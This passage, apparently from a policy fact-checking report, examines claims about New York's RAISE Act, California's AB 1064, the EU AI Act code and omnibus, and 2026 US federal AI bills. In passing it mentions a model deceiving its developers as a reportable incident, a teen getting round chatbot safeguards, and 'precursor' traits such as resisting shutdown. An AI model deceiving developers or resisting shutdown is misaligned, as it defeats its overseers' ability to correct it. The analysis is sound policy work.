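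| Releasing a model | No state safety standard | Prohibited if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No state safety standard, but the developer must have filed a disclosure statement |
| Reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | No |

Suppose a company's tests show that its new model gives expert help with making a nerve agent, and the company releases it anyway. Under the June text of the RAISE Act, the attorney general could have sought a court order and a fine of up to $10 million, but would have had to convince a court that the risk was unreasonable. Under the amended text, the release breaks the law only if the company's own framework ruled it out, so a company that promises less in its framework has less to violate. The fine for a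 first violation is at most $1 million.

For a few months, the RAISE Act's requirements could reasonably be described in two ways, because Hochul had signed the June text together with an agreement to replace it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, she signed the amendments, which postponed the law to January 2027, on 27 March 2026. The June text was to take effect 90 days after becoming law, on 19 March, so its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models was formally in force for eight days.

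### The campaign against the RAISE Act

Before Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the American Innovators Network, an industry group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, ran advertisements in New York. Transformer found that the group's Google advertisements against the Act had cost almost $60,000 and appeared more than six million times. Some of the group's other advertisements presented the Act as bad for startups, and some warned that "overregulation could wipe out thousands" of technology jobs in the state.

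The warning about jobs was a forecast. The startup advertisements were false if they meant that the Act gave startups in general new duties. Under the June text, a distilled model, meaning a smaller model trained on the output of a larger one, counted as a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. But a startup that spent $6 million on one was still not a "large developer", because it would have needed 17 such models to pass $100 million in total. The Act could have covered a very well-funded startup, such as Transformer's example, Safe Superintelligence, which has no revenue but is thought to be training large models.

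Leading the Future, a much bigger opponent, is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. In November 2025 the group named Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan, as its first target. It accused him of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025). It also called the RAISE Act an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China. These value judgements and forecasts did not describe any provision of the bill.

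The group's first advertisement came out in December. *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning (2026)*, a magazine article about the race, quotes its warning that the Act "creates a chaotic patchwork of state rules" that would "CRUSH innovation", cost jobs and "fail to keep people safe". Only the first phrase can be checked. Taken literally, it was false, because one state's law cannot be a patchwork by itself. If it meant that New York's rules would differ from California's, it was accurate for the June text, which was then still current. The amendments later removed most of the differences. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the agreement as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy".

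Leading the Future did not mention the RAISE Act in its second advertisement, about six weeks after the first. It instead accused Bores of "building and selling the tech for ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency, during his years at the data company Palantir. Bores says he never worked on Palantir's ICE contract and left because he objected to it. City & State (2026) reported that his campaign sent the group's affiliate a letter calling the statements "false and defamatory". The dispute is about Bores's work history, so it cannot be settled by reading a bill. Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, explained that ICE would be "a potent issue" in a Democratic primary. Joe Lonsdale, one of the group's founding backers, co-founded Palantir.

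### What Bores and his supporters claimed

Bores told CNBC that his opponents "don't want there to be any regulation whatsoever", in an interview reported by Newsio (2025). This claim about their motives went further than their public statements, which attacked state laws. His December statement that the negotiated RAISE Act went "beyond SB 53", quoted in Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), was better supported. New York's law has a shorter reporting deadline and higher penalties for repeat violations, and it allows a new state office to write further rules.

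Gounardes went further and called it "the strongest law in the country". Bores used almost the same words in *The Nation* in June 2026, three months after the amendments had removed the ban on dangerous releases. Calling the law the strongest is a judgement about which provisions matter most, and SB 53 has whistleblower protections that New York's law lacks. Bores also wrote that the Act makes developers "report serious misuse of their systems". That was closer to the June 2025 text, which counted some unauthorised uses as reportable incidents even if nobody had been hurt. The amended law requires a report only after actual harm, except when a model deceives its own developers.

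The clearest false claim about the June text came from its supporters. In a letter dated 12 December and published by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), New York parents, some of whom had lost children to harms they linked to chatbots and social media, asked Hochul to sign the bill. They wrote that it would stop a company from releasing a model that the company found "encourages self-harm in minors" until it fixed the problem. But the ban covered only critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The harm also had to involve a weapon of mass destruction or an AI acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. A chatbot that injured enough teenagers might have qualified, but most models that encouraged self-harm would have fallen far below the threshold.

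The letter also described the bill as covering only companies "spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year", but the threshold was $100 million in total, over any number of years. The Tech Oversight Project had encouraged the main misunderstanding on 17 November, when it said in a press release that the bill's safety plans would protect people from chatbots "already claiming young people's lives".

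### The primary

Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to fellow Assembly member Micah Lasher, according to a projection reported in CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026). The primary mattered more than the general election because the district is overwhelmingly Democratic.

The result is weak evidence about what voters thought of the RAISE Act. Lasher had worked for Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and the other candidates included Jack Schlossberg, President Kennedy's grandson. Leading the Future had also shifted its focus from AI to immigration. Months earlier, one person familiar with the industry's spending had predicted that the group would "defeat one of eight candidates and call it a victory."

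The campaign may have had more effect on other legislators. Adam Billen of Encode AI, an advocacy group, thought it was meant to scare them away from regulating AI. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator who works on technology bills, called the attacks on Bores "terrifying". But she said the pressure had made sponsors in different states more willing to help one another.

### AB 1064 and the "total ban"

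AB 1064 dealt with companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote the bill, and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media backed it. Tech Policy Press reported that the bill would have barred companies from offering these chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges. The attorney general could have sought penalties. According to the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, children and parents could also have sued for damages.

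Technology companies argued that AB 1064 could amount to a ban for minors. Newsom agreed when he vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025, writing that its restrictions were so broad that it "may unintentionally lead to a total ban". An analysis by the California Legislature reproduces his veto message.

Whether the bill would have been a ban depends on the words "foreseeably capable". Suppose a company tests a chatbot thoroughly and it never encourages self-harm. A 16-year-old then gets around the safeguards by asking for a short story about a character who hurts herself, and the chatbot responds with encouragement. The company didn't expect that conversation, but chatbot developers know that users find ways around safeguards. If that general knowledge makes the failure foreseeable, almost no chatbot that writes freely could comply, and the clause would work as a ban. The word "capable" supports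 this reading because it concerns what a chatbot can do, however rarely.

The bill's defenders could answer that "foreseeably" must exclude some conceivable failures, because otherwise the word would be pointless, and so would a clause that allowed companies to offer safe chatbots. On this view, a company would be responsible for failures that sensible testing should reveal, and it could keep a well-designed product on the market. The wording reasonably supports both views, so the claim that AB 1064 amounted to a ban was a disputed reading.

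Newsom acknowledged some of this uncertainty by writing "may", but not when he went on to argue that California could not prepare young people for AI "by preventing their use of these tools altogether". He also referred to "conversational AI tools", a broader category than companion chatbots. An Associated Press story in Newsday (2025) assumed the strict reading when it reported that businesses would have had to "ensure the technology couldn't" behave in these ways, leaving out the word "foreseeably", on which the dispute depends.

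The bill's backers rejected the idea that it was a ban. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) described the bill as requiring chatbots to meet "fundamental safety requirements" before companies offered them to minors, and blamed the veto on industry pressure. This description of the bill's purpose was fair, but it did not explain how a company could prove that a chatbot was incapable of foreseeable harm. Supporters told Axios, in *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), that they were open to discussing what Newsom would accept. Bauer-Kahan planned to reintroduce the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Faces Pressure Campaign Over AI Chatbots' Child Safety* (2025).

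Some of the confusion came from a second bill, State Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243, which created California's break reminders for young chatbot users. Newsom signed it the same day he vetoed AB 1064. Three weeks earlier, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom's Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025) had called AB 1064 "the only bill on his desk" that would protect children from companion chatbots. This was false if SB 243 offered children any protection. StateScoop confused the two bills, reporting that Padilla had introduced the vetoed bill and that it would have required a reminder every three hours.

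### Whether better drafting reduced false claims

Narrower drafting seems to have made the debate over SB 53 more accurate. The business groups' letter made errors about a reporting schedule and a revenue threshold, but these were much less serious than the 2024 claim about jail. The comparison is not quite fair, because the groups were writing to legislators who knew the bill, while many of the worst claims about SB 1047 were written for the public.

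Writing exemptions into the definitions had mixed results. The RAISE Act's $100 million threshold did not stop advertisements about harm to startups. A more precise definition can also be harder to summarise. SB 53's two tiers led both opponents and sympathetic journalists to make the opposite mistake of saying that smaller developers had no duties.

Involving companies early did more to divide the industry than to make the debate more accurate. Anthropic supported SB 53, saying that it had considered the lessons of SB 1047. Bores gave the leading AI companies a draft of the RAISE Act in 2024 and another before he introduced it, and he later dropped a requirement for outside audits. He told Transformer that some companies gave detailed comments, while certain California venture capital groups declined to give any and then paid for the campaign against the bill. If so, the investors may have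 seen little point in improving a bill they thought no state should pass.

Opponents of the RAISE Act relied mainly on forecasts and on the argument that AI rules should be federal. Neither was new, and Lofgren had already said in 2024 that the subject belonged to Congress. But the federal argument became more useful to opponents after the fight over the moratorium, and a sponsor cannot answer it by amending a clause. Many supporters also accept part of it. Anthropic wrote that frontier AI safety is "ideally addressed at the federal level", and Bores said the same of his own bill. In February 2026 he published a plan for federal rules that included independent safety testing (Axios, *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan*, 2026).

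Opponents of AB 1064 raised a plausible objection to a particular phrase in the bill. Bauer-Kahan could have weakened that objection by requiring reasonable care to prevent the listed harms, but families would then have had to meet a harder standard in court. The campaign against the RAISE Act's sponsor continued after the Act was amended. Leading the Future's affiliate spent nearly $120,000 on its December advertisement about the Act. After Hochul agreed to bring the law largely into line with California's, the group spent about $1 million on an advertisement about Palantir.

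## The EU code of practice and the proposal to amend the AI Act, 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the AI Act was law, and Europeans were arguing about how companies should comply with it and whether to change it. In July the European Commission published a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, which Meta refused to sign. In November the Commission proposed amending the Act as part of a package. It called the amendments "simplification", while campaigners called the package a historic rollback of digital rights.

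### What the code is

Articles 53 and 55 of the Act set out the duties for general-purpose models only briefly, and Article 56 provides for codes of practice to fill in the detail. Independent experts drafted the first code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties took effect.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code as "a voluntary tool" with three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, which covers every provider, and the Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55, which covers only models with systemic risk.

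A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they keep to the code. But following every measure does not guarantee that a company complies with the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, states in recital 41 that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Companies that do not sign have the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 and must show compliance in some other way.

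Press reports blurred the difference between the code and the law. A Reuters story, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*, called the code "part of the AI Act". That was false because the Act provides for codes but does not contain this one. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* referred to the "planned EU AI law" almost a year after the Act entered into force.

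### Meta's two claims about the code

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced Meta's refusal to sign the code on LinkedIn on 18 July. He made two checkable claims, both quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). He said the code contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" and introduced "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers". He didn't name any of these measures, but several commitments in the code do go further than the wording of the two articles.

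| Commitment in the code | Nearest duty in the Act | What the code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Build in safeguards against outputs that infringe copyright | Article 53(1)(c): have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | The article does not mention outputs |
| Name a contact for copyright complaints | Article 53(1)(c) | The article does not mention complaints |
| Have independent outsiders evaluate models with systemic risk, with some exceptions | Article 55(1)(a): evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods | The article does not specify who evaluates |
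| Report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days | Article 55(1)(c): report serious incidents "without undue delay" | A fixed deadline |
| Promote a "healthy risk culture" | Article 55(1)(b): assess and reduce systemic risks | The article does not mention company culture |

Most of these commitments turn a general duty into a specific one, which is the purpose of a code. A copyright policy should cover what the model produces, and "without undue delay" has to be defined as a number of days. The commitment on company culture is the best example for Meta's case, but under Article 56(2) codes should cover "at least" the duties in Articles 53 and 55, so the legislators allowed for a code that did more. Kaplan could accurately have written that the code contains measures the two articles do not spell out. His claim that these go "far beyond the scope" of the Act is a disputed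 reading, and a weak one for most of the measures.

His claim about uncertainty was also disputed. The Commission promised signatories "more legal certainty", and a developer deciding what counts as adequate testing gets more help from a detailed chapter of the code than from one sentence in Article 55. But the code gives no presumption of conformity, so a company could follow it and still have to defend itself. As it stood in July 2025, the Act also let the Commission give a code "general validity" throughout the EU, and it was unclear how that would have affected companies that had not signed.

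Kaplan pointed to a letter in which 44 large European businesses, including Siemens and Airbus, had asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock", according to TipRanks' *Meta Platforms won’t sign EU’s AI code, Kaplan says*. He wrote that Meta shared their concerns about "over-reach". But the letter is poor evidence of what the code contains, because the businesses published it on 3 July, a week before the final code appeared, and asked to postpone duties under the Act.

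ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* reported that, according to the Commission, companies that had not signed the code would have to show compliance by other means and might face more scrutiny. The Commission did not dispute Kaplan's claims measure by measure. It declined a request from Mistral and other European companies to delay the Act for two years.

Most of Meta's competitors signed the code. OpenAI called it a workable way to meet the rules, according to The Decoder, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, welcomed the Commission's direct engagement with the industry. Google, Amazon, Anthropic and IBM are also on the Commission's list, as is Mistral, which had asked for a delay. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which makes it clearer which parts of the code it objected to than Kaplan's post did for Meta. Companies may have signed to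 have an easier relationship with the regulator, so signing does not prove that they thought every measure fell within the Act.

Meta could not be fined for refusing to sign the code, because refusing breaks no law. If a model provider breaks Article 53 or 55, Article 101 caps the fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The often-quoted 7% cap applies to the practices that Article 5 prohibits. On Meta's 2024 revenue of about $164.5 billion, the maximum fine would be about $4.9 billion at 3% and $11.5 billion at 7%. The Commission had no power to impose the 3% fine until August 2026.

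American officials tended to speak more generally. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, which was a forecast rather than a claim about the text of a law.

### From the proposal to the amended Act

On 19 November 2025 the Commission published the Digital Omnibus on AI, a proposal to amend the AI Act. "Omnibus" is EU jargon for a law that amends several others. The Commission said it proposed the changes mainly because the technical standards that companies needed for the high-risk rules were late, as were many of the national authorities that would enforce those rules.

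The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), and Parliament adopted amendments on 26 March. A disagreement over Annex I, the Act's list of product-safety laws, delayed a deal that negotiators had expected in late April. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The new Regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties would have begun.

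| Subject | Act as passed in 2024 | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Law since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring (Annex III) | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards or other support are ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the same decision, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
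| Staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | Companies must take measures to ensure it "to their best extent" | The Commission and governments must "encourage" companies | Companies must take measures to support it |
| Public registration of systems that a provider has judged not to be high-risk | Required | Abolished | Required, with less information |
| Sensitive personal data for bias checks | Providers of high-risk systems, if "strictly necessary" | Any provider or deployer, if "necessary" | Any provider or deployer, if "strictly necessary" |
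| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child-abuse material | No specific prohibition | No specific prohibition | Prohibited from 2 December 2026, with conditions |

Several descriptions of the Omnibus that were accurate in 2025 are therefore out of date. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the texts, correctly stated that AI literacy "would no longer be a legal obligation" for companies under the proposal, but this description does not apply to the current law. Inside Privacy's *Digital Omnibus Package Series* usefully warned that the text was likely to change during the negotiations.

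The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, states that the Act "already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028". This is right for most purposes, although public authorities have until August 2030 to make some older high-risk systems comply. The rules may also change again, because the Commission must specify by August 2027 where product-safety laws already give equivalent protection, so that some of the Act's duties can be relaxed for those products.

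### "Simplification"

In its accompanying memorandum, the European Commission presented the proposal as "simplification and burden reduction without lowering the protection" of health, safety and fundamental rights. It estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and did not carry out a full impact assessment.

"Simplification" accurately described some clauses. Small companies could already file shorter technical documents, and the proposal extended this to somewhat larger ones. Organisations that certify both medical devices and AI systems would apply for approval once instead of twice.

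Simplification was the wrong word for the clauses on literacy and registration, because the Commission proposed to delete companies' duties rather than make them simpler. For example, a company that sells software for sorting job applications into folders might decide that the system is not high-risk because it performs only a preparatory task. The 2024 Act required the company to register the system in a public database. Under the proposal, it would instead have kept its reasoning on file and shown it to an authority on request, so rejected applicants and journalists would not have known that there was a decision to question. The final text restored the registration but no longer required the entry to include the provider's summary of its reasons or the list of countries where it offers the system. The public can still see which exemption the provider relied on.

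The Commission also overstated the old literacy duty. Its proposal described Article 4 as an obligation "to ensure AI literacy". This left out the words "to their best extent", which required companies only to try. Under the amended Article 4, companies need not "guarantee any specific level" of literacy, but the original did not require a guarantee either. Opponents of SB 1047 had made a similar mistake about reasonable assurance.

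The memorandum's most important claim about the text was that the amendments did not affect "the scope of the regulated AI systems" or the requirements for them. The Commission had a fair argument, because the categories of high-risk system and the main technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15 stayed almost the same. But Article 111 exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Moving the starting date therefore changes which systems the law covers.

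For example, a company might launch a CV-ranking tool in October 2027. The tool would have had to meet the high-risk requirements at launch under the original dates. Under the new dates, the company can keep selling it to private employers after 2 December 2027 without meeting those requirements, as long as it doesn't change the design. Software rarely stays unchanged for long, so the exemption may not last, and discrimination and data protection laws still apply. The Commission's claim was a disputed reading, accurate for the categories but not for every system launched during the delay.

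Some critics thought the Omnibus simplified too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the Act overregulates and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real", because they mainly gave Brussels more time. Her description fits the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring, which will apply later with much the same content. It fits industrial machinery less well, since the final Regulation moved machines out of the Act's ordinary high-risk regime and into their own safety law. But the Commission must add matching AI requirements to that law by August 2028, so manufacturers may not notice much difference.

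### "Rollback"

"Rollback" implies that a law removes or weakens existing protections, which was accurate for the Commission's AI proposal of November 2025. The proposal would have ended two duties, loosened the test for using sensitive data and postponed rules meant to protect job applicants and other people. Whether the change was "historic" is a value judgement.

That description is only partly accurate for the final Regulation. The final text keeps the delay and the gap for systems launched during it, and it weakens the literacy duty. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights must now request a company's documents through a market surveillance authority. But the claims that the Omnibus abolished registration or let companies use sensitive data whenever "necessary" apply to a different version of the text. The Regulation also adds a protection by banning AI systems for making non-consensual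 sexual images. The ban covers systems intended for that purpose and systems whose providers fail to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable misuse.

Many people who spoke of a rollback were talking about more than the AI Act. On the same day as the AI proposal, the Commission published a second proposal, the Digital Omnibus, which covered the GDPR (the EU's main privacy law), the rules on confidential communications and other digital laws. Regulation 2026/1744 comes from the AI proposal alone and does not amend the GDPR. An accurate complaint about the proposed GDPR changes is therefore false as a description of the amended AI Act.

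The mistake was easy to make because the two proposals shared a name and both dealt with AI and personal data. The AI proposal covered the use of sensitive data, such as information on health or ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, while the other had a separate clause on using personal data to develop AI. WiredGov's *EU simplification agenda* gave the AI measures their own heading but introduced the changes together as those of "the Omnibus". It also described the proposal as ending registration for "certain high-risk AI systems", but the clause concerned systems that their providers had judged *not* to be high-risk.

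The EU's data protection authorities issued separate opinions on the two proposals. In January 2026 the EDPB and EDPS (2026), the board of national regulators and the supervisor of the EU's own institutions, supported the aim of the AI proposal but asked for stronger safeguards. In February they raised "serious concerns" about the other proposal's changes to data protection law, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026). Campaigners had a stronger case for the word "rollback" if they meant the whole package, but listeners could not tell from the word which law was at risk.

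### Whether naming an article helped

The regulators' January opinion is the best evidence that precise objections worked. Reed Smith's *EDPB and EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus* explains that the regulators asked legislators to restore the strict necessity test for sensitive data and to limit the new uses to cases where bias could do serious enough harm. Article 4a of the final Regulation requires strict necessity, and it limits the new users to cases where bias is likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to illegal discrimination. The regulators also opposed ending registration, and the final Regulation kept it. Parliament's proposals on sensitive data followed their opinion, so the match is probably not a coincidence, though official regulators would have had more influence than most critics whatever they wrote.

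The EDPB and EDPS had less success with the timetable. According to Digital Policy Alert's *EDPB and EDPS adopted Joint Opinion 1/2026 on Digital Omnibus on AI*, they wanted any delay to be as short as possible and suggested keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. Legislators cut the extra time for marking AI-generated content from six months to four. They also made the Commission's latest possible dates for the high-risk duties the actual dates.

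Those dates gave the businesses that had made the broadest demand most of what they wanted. The Commission refused a two-year delay in July 2025 and four months later proposed one of up to 16 months for uses such as hiring. Industry kept pressing during the negotiations, and DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) complained of "artificial time pressure". The campaign was general, but it was supported by the specific fact that the standards were not ready. Had they been ready, the Commission would have found it much harder to describe a postponement as technical.

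Meta's complaint had no visible effect on the code. The 2026 Regulation removed the Commission's power to give codes general validity, which made it safer for companies to stay outside the code. The Commission justified this by saying it should keep such powers only where strictly necessary, and nothing in the Regulation connects the change to Meta. Kaplan had not mentioned that power, although it would have given him a better argument than the claim about the Act's scope.

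## Federal bills of 2026: preemption, data centers and superintelligence

Supporters of federal preemption kept drafting bills after the 2025 moratorium failed. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had defended the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws on developing AI models. Other members of Congress wanted to stop parts of the industry. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed a halt to building AI data centers, and in September he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. People debated the ban for almost three weeks before its text was available.

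### The Great American AI Act draft

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a 269-page discussion draft dated 2 June. On its first page, the spaces for a number and a committee are blank, and the words "introduced the following bill" are part of the standard form for House bills.

Under the preemption clause in section 121, no state or local government could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The claim that Congress would stop states from passing AI laws was false of the 2025 moratorium, but it would be accurate for this draft if limited to laws on developing models.

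The sponsors' own account of the clause is in its findings, which give the purpose as preempting state rules "specifically targeting artificial intelligence model development". That matches the operative text. The findings leave out the limits, which come afterwards:

- States keep their generally applicable laws and the remedies available under common law.
- They keep laws on anything that happens when a model is deployed or later, including how people use it.
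- They keep the powers that the draft itself would give them.
- The preemption lapses after three years unless Congress renews it.

Under the draft, development ends at deployment, which means making a model available for others to use, copy or combine with other software. A headline saying the draft would freeze state consumer protections would therefore be wrong about most of them. States could still punish deceptive selling, and California could still require chatbots to remind children to take a break. Most of the 1,000 state AI bills that supporters of preemption often cited would also fall outside the clause.

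The draft's definitions give critics better evidence. They define an AI model as any set of weights that a machine learning process has calculated from training data, with no minimum size, and they count a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model as a developer. If a state required firms that build hiring software to check their training data for bias, section 121 would block the rule because it regulates training, even though it would protect job applicants. The draft's rules for frontier developers would not fill the gap, because they cover only companies that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and had over $50 million in revenue the year before.

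Part of SB 53, California's law on frontier models, would probably survive. The draft defines development to include "evaluating and deciding, prior to deployment" whether a model is safe enough, so California could no longer make companies explain how they test models before release. It could still require reports of incidents after release. It is unclear whether the draft would preempt a ban on releasing dangerous models, like the one that Governor Hochul had removed from New York's RAISE Act. Such a ban regulates deployment, but a developer can obey it only by evaluating the model beforehand.

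The draft would also create federal duties that states could help enforce. Developers with over $500 million in revenue would have to hire federally licensed auditors, who would review them every six months. State attorneys general who opted in could sue for up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A developer that ignored the audit requirement for 30 days could owe $30 million, while SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million. Like the preemption, the audit section would expire after three years.

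The clause in section 121 that protects common law applies only to "this section". Section 112 separately makes licensed auditors immune from lawsuits under state and federal law over catastrophes involving models they audited, except for deaths and serious injuries that an auditor caused through wilful misconduct. A supporter who quoted the section 121 clause to claim that the draft left state common law alone would therefore be wrong.

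### The data center moratorium

Sanders's earlier U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214, 25 March 2026), would stop anyone from building or upgrading an AI data center from the day the bill became law. A Senate draft from the evening before has the same drafting number as the bill.

The definition covers any site where someone develops or runs AI models "at scale", which the draft doesn't define. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack, even if they run no AI. For example, the ban would apply to a 25-megawatt center with liquid cooling that only stored films.

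Sanders wrote on X that he was introducing "a moratorium on new data centers", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. This description left out the ban on upgrades and was too broad, because the bill would still allow smaller centers that do no AI work. The bill's long title has both faults. Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, in the Guardian, reported that the moratorium applied to AI centers, though its headline did not specify this. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction* was the most exact, describing a halt to "the construction or upgrading" of AI data centers.

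The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned that a moratorium would "limit internet capacity" and eliminate hundreds of thousands of jobs. The first of these forecasts has some support in the text, since the 20-megawatt test could cover ordinary cloud computing.

The ban would end only after Congress had passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly terminated the moratorium. Those laws would have to provide for federal approval of AI products before release and for sharing the industry's gains with workers. Under those laws, any new data center would need the consent of nearby communities, and it would have to create union jobs, not raise consumers' electricity bills and receive no government subsidies. *AI relies on data centers* (2026), published in Reason, a libertarian magazine, opposed the bill but said it would "rightly outlaw" taxpayer subsidies. That was false,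 because the bill left the subsidy rule to a later law. The bill itself only requires the Energy Secretary's quarterly reports to certify that each center has used no subsidies, and it sets no penalty for a center that has.

The conditions also cannot bind a later Congress, which could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them.

### Twenty days without a text

On 3 September, Sanders's office announced the superintelligence ban in a press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which called the bill "forthcoming legislation". Sanders and Casar also released a short summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, but no bill text.

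Several outlets nevertheless reported that the sponsors had introduced a bill. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) had the mistake in its headline by 12:10 that afternoon. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* used the phrase "Introduced today", and MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, gave 3 September as the date of introduction. An AI-generated entry in an international database of AI incidents, the OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026), made the same error. Other reporters got it right, including Stoll, who wrote in the conservative Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’* that Sanders "plans to introduce" the legislation.

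This matters because readers who believe that a bill exists will assume that somebody has checked the description against it, and nobody outside the sponsors' circle could have done so. MeriTalk's other mistake could be checked against the sponsors' summary. It reported that the pause on advanced AI would last until Congress set safety rules, but under the summary a new federal agency would set them, without needing another vote in Congress.

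The sponsors' two documents were inconsistent. Three journalists, including Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, described the text when it came out on 23 September, and the magazine Reason later quoted parts of it. The last column of the table relies on their accounts.

| Subject | Summary, 3 September | Press release, 3 September | Bill, 23 September, as reported |
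|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains or tasks | AI that can "surpass human intelligence" | AI that outperforms people in most domains or tasks |
| Threat to humanity | Able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government | Able to overthrow human governments | Able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
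| Dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown | A new agency supervises their removal | A ban on systems that have them | A ban on systems with any of six "precursor" traits |
| Models under the pause | "Advanced AI", with no definition | "Advanced AI", with no definition | Those trained with at least 10^25 operations |

The difference between "match" and "surpass" mattered that same day. OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI that equals human reasoning. If Brockman was right, the summary's definition would have made Astra illegal, while the press release's might not have. Readers of the two official documents could therefore have disagreed about whether the sponsors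 wanted to ban a product that had just gone on sale.

None of the four grades can apply to claims made about the bill in those twenty days, because no public version of it existed to compare them with. On 9 September a conservative site ran The Patriot Post's *Sanders Wants to Criminalize AI* (2026). The headline went well beyond both of the sponsors' documents, which proposed banning superintelligence and pausing advanced systems. The list of precursor traits would have given the headline more support, but the summary didn't include it.

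Sanders and Casar gave the text of their bill first to the Associated Press, whose story Fortune published on the morning of 23 September as *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The bill still had no number that afternoon, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It later became S. 5493.

The bill already had some supporters. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, told the Associated Press that "a ban on superintelligence development" would be a positive change, and an OpenAI safety researcher gave a similar reason. Both were talking about superintelligence, not the precursor traits, which could affect far more of their colleagues' work. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited the sponsors with taking the risk seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

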